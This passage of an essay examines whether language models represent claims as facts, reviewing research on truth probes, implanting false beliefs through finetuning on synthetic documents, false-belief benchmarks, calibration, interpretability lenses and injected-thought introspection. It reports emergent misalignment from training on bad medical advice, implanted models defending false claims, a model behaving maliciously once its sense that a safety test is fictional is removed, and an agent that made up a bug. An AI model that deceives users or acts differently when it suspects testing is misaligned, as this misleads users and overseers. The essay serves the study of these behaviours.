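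They compared this with two deeper kinds of training. Open Character Training teaches a model a character's whole outlook, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. The other trains a model on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow material makes a model behave badly in many other ways. On their scale, a shift of 1 would move a claim from the average reading for false statements to the average for true ones.

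| Training of Llama 3.3 | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Stands by the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not strictly comparable because it covers different claims. Its shift is for statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities, while its two percentages are for a wider mixture. Still, the character-trained model stood by its false claims at least as often as the misaligned one, even though its shift was less than half as large. How firmly a model sticks to a claim apparently depends on more than the probe reading.

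The model trained on answers in character often gave up the false claim when the user asked "Are you sure?", but kept speaking as the character. It stood by claims that were true both then and now in 64.9% of cases. So something in the model distinguishes what Darwin got right from what he got wrong. The probes may detect part of this distinction. The model stood by claims with a fairly low probe reading about 7% of the time and by those with a fairly high one about 27% of the time. But Sturgeon and colleagues didn't test whether changing the activations would change the answers, so the signal might only accompany whatever makes the model retract.

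Role play reversed the readings in one study and barely moved them in the other. The studies used different models and probes, but the difference in context probably matters more. The conversations about chakras contained many assertions about the topic of the test questions, while the Darwin prompt described a person and didn't mention the aether. A model's readings may change only when the context contains the relevant claims, stated as the model's own. Testing both kinds of context on the same model would help settle this.

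### Facts implanted by further training

If a conversation can change the signal temporarily, further training might change it permanently. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3, usually one at a time. One was that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. For each fact, they had another model write tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true, then trained Llama on these and ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried stating the fact persuasively in a prompt or editing the weights directly.

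One test was whether the model used the fact in tasks that didn't mention it. For example, someone who believed the claim about the hotter oven would write different software for a smart oven and expect bakeries to spend more on maintenance. The prompt and the documents usually affected the model's answers in this way, except with the most absurd facts, but direct editing mostly failed to.

The difference between prompting and training on documents appeared when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. When told to answer from first principles, or when a second model argued against the claim over four turns, the prompted model often gave the claim up. The model trained on documents mostly kept to it and even argued back. Giving it more time to reason didn't change this. In one case, Qwen3, a model trained to reason at length, wrote that 350 °F is common advice but still answered 450 °F.

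An ordinary truth probe could not distinguish these two conditions. For most facts, it classified the implanted claim as true and the correct one as false after either treatment. This supports the suspicion that such probes detect what is true within the current context. A probe can therefore classify a claim as true whether the model treats it as settled or will drop it at the first objection.

Slocum and colleagues then used a stricter test on a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts. They trained probes to separate the false facts from everything true, and tested them on held-out facts. The probes detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events, including all those after the model's original training data ended. For these, the researchers found no single direction that separated the false fact from genuine knowledge.

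A probe can find a difference without the model disbelieving the fact. The artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on that. The probe also relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. This is more interesting, because we would expect a model to mark a claim as hypothetical if it kept that claim separate from what it accepts.

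The most implausible facts led to inconsistent behaviour. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. This resembles a person typing an old password out of habit. Labelling the training documents as false also weakened the effect of training only for these implausible facts. The label made little difference for more plausible ones, much as red print did not stop people from using the false statements in a crime report.

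Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion weights to accept whatever appears inside a tag called "facts". They generated about ten thousand false facts and several hundred documents for each. Every training example began with one of these facts inside the tag, followed by a document that assumed it was true. They then put new false facts in the tag and measured how often the model relied on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training with 100 facts and 0.86 with ten thousand.

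The tag is a rare example of a label that turns into a functional marker. For the untrained model, the word "facts" was just part of the text, like Frege's stroke on paper. The model's answers could follow the content, but they nearly always cited the prompt as the source. After training, the tag made the model use the content as it uses its other knowledge. Its answers even included invented supporting evidence and described the true account as outdated.

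Sutradhar and Roger also translated activations from the model's middle layers into the words those activations make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared often when the untrained model processed a false fact from the tag, but in the trained model they appeared no more often than for true facts. The trained model therefore lacked one sign of rejection, though this doesn't show that it had marked the fact as true. It also accepted the fact less firmly than a model trained on documents about that fact alone, giving it up more often when the user asked whether it was sure and then cited authoritative sources against the fact.

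## Do language models know that something is a fact?

A calculator given y = 2x + 1 and x = 5 answers 11. If someone asks a chat model to suppose that the calculator had answered 12, the model can work out that x would have to be 5.5, or that the equation would have to be y = 2x + 2. Asked for the real answer, it still gives 11, and it can estimate how likely that is to be right. The calculator can do none of this, so Perner and Dienes denied that it represents its answer as a fact.

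A language model has learned from a vast number of sentences that contain "suppose", "in fact" and "I'm fairly sure", so it might use these phrases in the right places without any state that indicates whether a proposition is a fact. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, which covers 41 models, gives some support to this possibility. Both people and models attributed false beliefs more readily after "John thinks..." than after "John looks in the...". The effect in people was well within the range for the models, so patterns in language might be enough to produce it. However, only 34% of the models responded to what the story implied John knew, and none fully accounted for how people respond to it.

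People also learn these phrases from other speakers, so their origin is weak evidence about whether a model knows that something is a fact. It matters more whether the state that produces the words also affects how the model uses the proposition. A conversation alone can't show this, because the household robot could also print "fact" in the right places.

### Open questions and discredited premises

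Withholding judgement is hard to detect from a model's answers. "I don't know" may just be the default refusal that a familiar name would have suppressed, and a confident guess doesn't show that the model treats the matter as settled. An expert comment in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs* cites an OpenAI study, according to which models invent answers because evaluations reward confidence over admitting ignorance. If so, a model may know that it is guessing, like a student who guesses in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

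A model's response to an open question is more informative. If a user says that a café may have closed, the model should suggest calling before going there. Chat models often do this, but the user has already told them that the matter is uncertain. The test is harder when the uncertainty is in the model's own stored information and the conversation doesn't mention it.

A language model is better able to contest an inference than the robot that kept "rain today" in its memory on a dry day. A chat model that concludes, from a visitor's claim, that the table is free can write this inference down, and its attention mechanism can retrieve the sentence later. If the user then explains that the visitor was looking at the wrong shelf, the model can withdraw the conclusion or keep it as a hypothesis without changing its weights. Dienes and Perner's point that one part of a network can't pass its weights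 to another still applies to what the model learned in training, but not to what it has written.

### When a user believes something false

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues built a benchmark on belief, knowledge and fact in *Belief in the Machine* (2024) to test whether models can hold a claim to be false while discussing it, and published results for 24 models in 2025. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models from GPT-4o onwards correctly judged about 91% of both true and false statements. Older models correctly judged 84.8% of the true statements but only 71.5% of the false ones, so they leaned towards accepting claims, much as Gilbert's participants did.

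The models had more trouble with the user's false beliefs than with other people's. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. Newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that X", their accuracy fell by only 1.6%. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that newer models acknowledged 95% of other people's false beliefs but 62.6% of the user's.

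The models tended to correct the user, so they had apparently rejected the claim, and this interfered with answering a question about what the user believes. Their failure therefore doesn't show that models can't hold a claim as false. In Dienes and Perner's order of explicitness, the question concerns an attitude, which is a level above factuality. The results for Mary suggest that newer models can usually distinguish what someone believes from what is true.

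Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated this task in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, using ten openly available models, including Qwen 3.5, and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. In 43% of a sample of their written reasoning, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, they answered correctly 25% of the time with this kind of reasoning and 76% of the time with other reasoning.

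Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four expressions such as "believe" and "think". Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can do the task but confuse it with another. However, the right answer is always "yes", so an instruction that only made the models more agreeable would also raise their accuracy.

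Another experiment addressed this problem by weakening a model's attention to the claim while it answered. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, acknowledgement of false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at identifying false claims fell only from 83% to 80%. If the model had merely become more agreeable, its accuracy should have fallen much further. But the other nine models showed small, mixed or no effects, so the experiment is good evidence of task confusion in only one of the ten models.

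Some models of 2026 therefore still fail the older test, though Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models. Models have improved more on FANToM, another older test, in which people leave and rejoin a conversation and the model has to say who knows what. A LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, describes a rerun with a fifth of the scenarios and a new grading method. On a strict score that requires every answer about a scenario to be right, GPT-5.5 reached 67.4, compared with 12.3 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 87.5 for humans. Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. In one scenario, Collin greets Nina as Elena, and a model was marked wrong after concluding that he thinks Nina knows what Elena heard.

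### Stated confidence and self-correction

A model's stated confidence is well calibrated if, for example, the model is right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. Good calibration doesn't show that the model's confidence reflects anything about a particular answer. Suppose a model gets 95% of questions about capital cities right and 60% of questions about minor athletes. It could be perfectly calibrated by saying "95%" for every capital and "60%" for every athlete, which requires learning only how hard each subject is. Experimenters also have to check, as they do with people sorting letter strings, whether the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong about the same subject.

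Changing a model's internal signals would be a stronger test. For example, researchers could strengthen the familiar-name signal and see whether the model's stated confidence rises too. If it does, the stated confidence depends on the signal that made the model answer. If the model instead says it is only guessing, some other state must be influencing its stated confidence.

Models respond to how confident users say they are. Nguyen and Salim tested sentences such as "I am 80% confident that X". When the stated confidence was between 0% and 80%, the five largest models acknowledged it at least 73% of the time, even for false claims. At 100%, accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points across these models, but hardly changed for true ones. The models may treat 80% as a remark about the user and 100% as a claim about the world that needs checking. This would be sensible in many conversations,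 but it doesn't show that they assign degrees of confidence to their own claims in the same way.

An experiment on self-correction is more relevant to a model's own claims. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) wrote the beginning of an answer for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and let the model continue. Some beginnings contained a factual error, such as the wrong capital city. Others attributed an obviously wrong preference to someone, such as a cost-of-living campaigner choosing higher food prices. Although nobody had told the model that anything was wrong, it corrected the error or stopped in nearly every case, and it argued for the wrong option only 3% of the time.

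The model behaved differently on matters of opinion, such as whether to put animal welfare ahead of cheaper food. When the researchers made it choose an option it had earlier rejected, it went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. They still found internal signs of an objection, as they had after factual errors. The model can therefore register a conflict without objecting openly.

Models can probably correct errors that researchers plant more easily than errors they make themselves. If a model made up which sport someone plays because it faintly remembered the name, the same memory may make the answer seem right when the model checks it. Stopping after an error is also weaker evidence than correcting it, because a model can stop without representing what was wrong.

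### Information that a model uses and information that it can report

Gurnee and colleagues found these signs with a method they call the Jacobian lens, which identifies what a model is ready to say even if it doesn't say it. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations *h* would affect the activations in the final layer, now and later in the text. They then averaged this over many positions in a thousand texts:

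J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying a model's current activations by J and converting the result into words gives a ranked list. A word ranks high if activations like these generally make the model more likely to output it. The average keeps the lens from depending on what comes next in one particular text.

The researchers used the lens to separate two ways a model can have the same information. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of the word "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

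Like the people who saw a dot in the wrong place but could touch it accurately, the model gives a report that conflicts with the information guiding its writing. In another experiment, when the model only had to continue a text, it broke the lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared on the lens's list. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number instead, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

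To break a line in the right place, a model only needs the line's length to affect its output. To state the length or give the first letter of that number as a word, it needs the length available as content it can use for different tasks. A similar result for factuality would show that the model can state a proposition's status and reason from it, and that this status also causes the model to rely on the proposition.

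The lens captures only a small part of what a model represents. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They split its representation of the item into the part captured by the lens and the rest, which contained about 93% of the variation. Swapping in the first part from a different item put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped in the rest. Much of a model's information could therefore affect its behavior without being available for it to report.

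Words about factuality also appear on the lens's list. "False" often appears after a planted factual error. When Sonnet 4.5 plays a character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often rank highly at the start of its turn, but not when it answers as itself. In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", apparently because the model had recognised the scenario as a test. Removing these representations could make it behave maliciously where it otherwise had not. The model seems to have represented the situation as unreal and acted differently as a result.

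This is close to explicit factuality, but predication may be missing. The lens produces a list of words without showing how they are connected. If "fictional" and "telephone" are both active, the list doesn't show whether the model represents the telephone, the conversation or the speaker as fictional. In Dienes and Perner's terms, the finding is better evidence that the model represents a bare property than that it represents *this proposition* as not a fact. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the model may connect the concepts in ways their method can't detect.

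### Reports about an injected thought

When a model says that it is unsure or has a certain thought, researchers usually don't know what internal state the report should match. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) created the state himself. He recorded a model's activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them to the model's activations while it processed an unrelated conversation. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected the injection and named the concept correctly.

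The model reported an injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. It also described the thought as unnaturally intense, but Lindsey warns that this may be an embellishment prompted by the question.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. The results depended heavily on the layer where they added the concept. Among usable answers, Qwen3 detected up to 54% of injections at its best layer, and Llama 3.1 detected up to 32%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen3 and 50 for Llama 3.1). But at their best layers, Qwen3 named the right concept only 14% of the time and Llama 3.1 only 13%.

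When Qwen3 named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. If it had partly recognised the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald also put the concept's name in the conversation beforehand, which helped the models name it much more than it helped them detect it. They conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without access to what it is, and then guess.

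Some of the detection may just be a tendency to say yes. With an injection at one of the better settings, Qwen3 said in 29% of its usable answers that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to questions about its own injected thoughts than to these control questions at the same setting, so the effect is probably real. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

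The models also seem to detect more than their answers show. On injection trials where they answered no, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection, but later layers suppressed this.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and Yang report that models can detect injections only after the training that turns them into assistants. Before that, the models have already been trained on the same sentences about thoughts and feelings, which counts against the idea that their reports are only phrases picked up from texts. But the assistant training could have taught them a new way of responding to unusual activations without giving them any general access to their own states.

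These experiments don't directly test factuality. The statement "There is an injected thought" is about the model's own processing, and a model can make it without representing the thought's content, as in the example of the stranger's name. To test factuality directly, an experiment would have to change whether a model treats a claim as true and then ask the model about the claim's factual status.

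### Are the words connected to the markers?

A defender of explicit factuality in models can argue that what a model says about factual status affects its reasoning. A model can use "the visitor was wrong" as a premise, withdraw what followed from it and explain why. It also uses the representations behind its words in reasoning it doesn't write out. When Gurnee and colleagues asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the representation of "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, and similar swaps worked in 70% of 50 questions for Sonnet 4.5.

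They also found that changing what a model would say can change what it does. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" in the middle of a task. Then, without asking any such question, they had it summarise work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had made one up. The training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the representations of words such as "honestly" and "truth" raised the score to 0.22, but doing this to the model before the training had no effect. So the representations a model uses to talk about honesty can also affect whether it presents an invention as a fact.

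A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that other states determine what a model relies on. The familiar-name signal, for example, takes effect before the model has any claim to assess. Models can write in Spanish while reporting that the text is French, and say no when their middle layers favour yes. Slocum and colleagues' model relied on an inverse cube law of gravity that it also called false. On this view, a model's statement that it is sure of something is like the robot's printout. It may usually be correct, but it plays no part in determining what the model relies on.

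The benchmark on users' beliefs favours neither view, because a model that corrects the user might be reasoning from the claim's status or producing a practised response. The swaps and the honesty training are better evidence for the defender, since they change behaviour by changing representations that the model also uses for speech. But they concern spiders and honesty in general, not the status of one proposition. Most of this evidence also comes from Anthropic's research on its own models. The suppressed "yes" and the inverse cube law favour the sceptic, though they show only that what a model says can differ from how it uses information, which happens in people too.

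The evidence that language models know something is a fact is stronger for claims in a conversation than for what a model has stored. Once somebody has written that the visitor was wrong, the model can repeat this and reason from it, so the status of the visitor's claim is available as content in at least a modest sense. When a model answers from memory, nothing in the conversation marks the answer as reliable. We don't yet know whether "I'm sure" then comes from the signals that made the model answer, and I think the sceptic's view is at least as plausible in this case.
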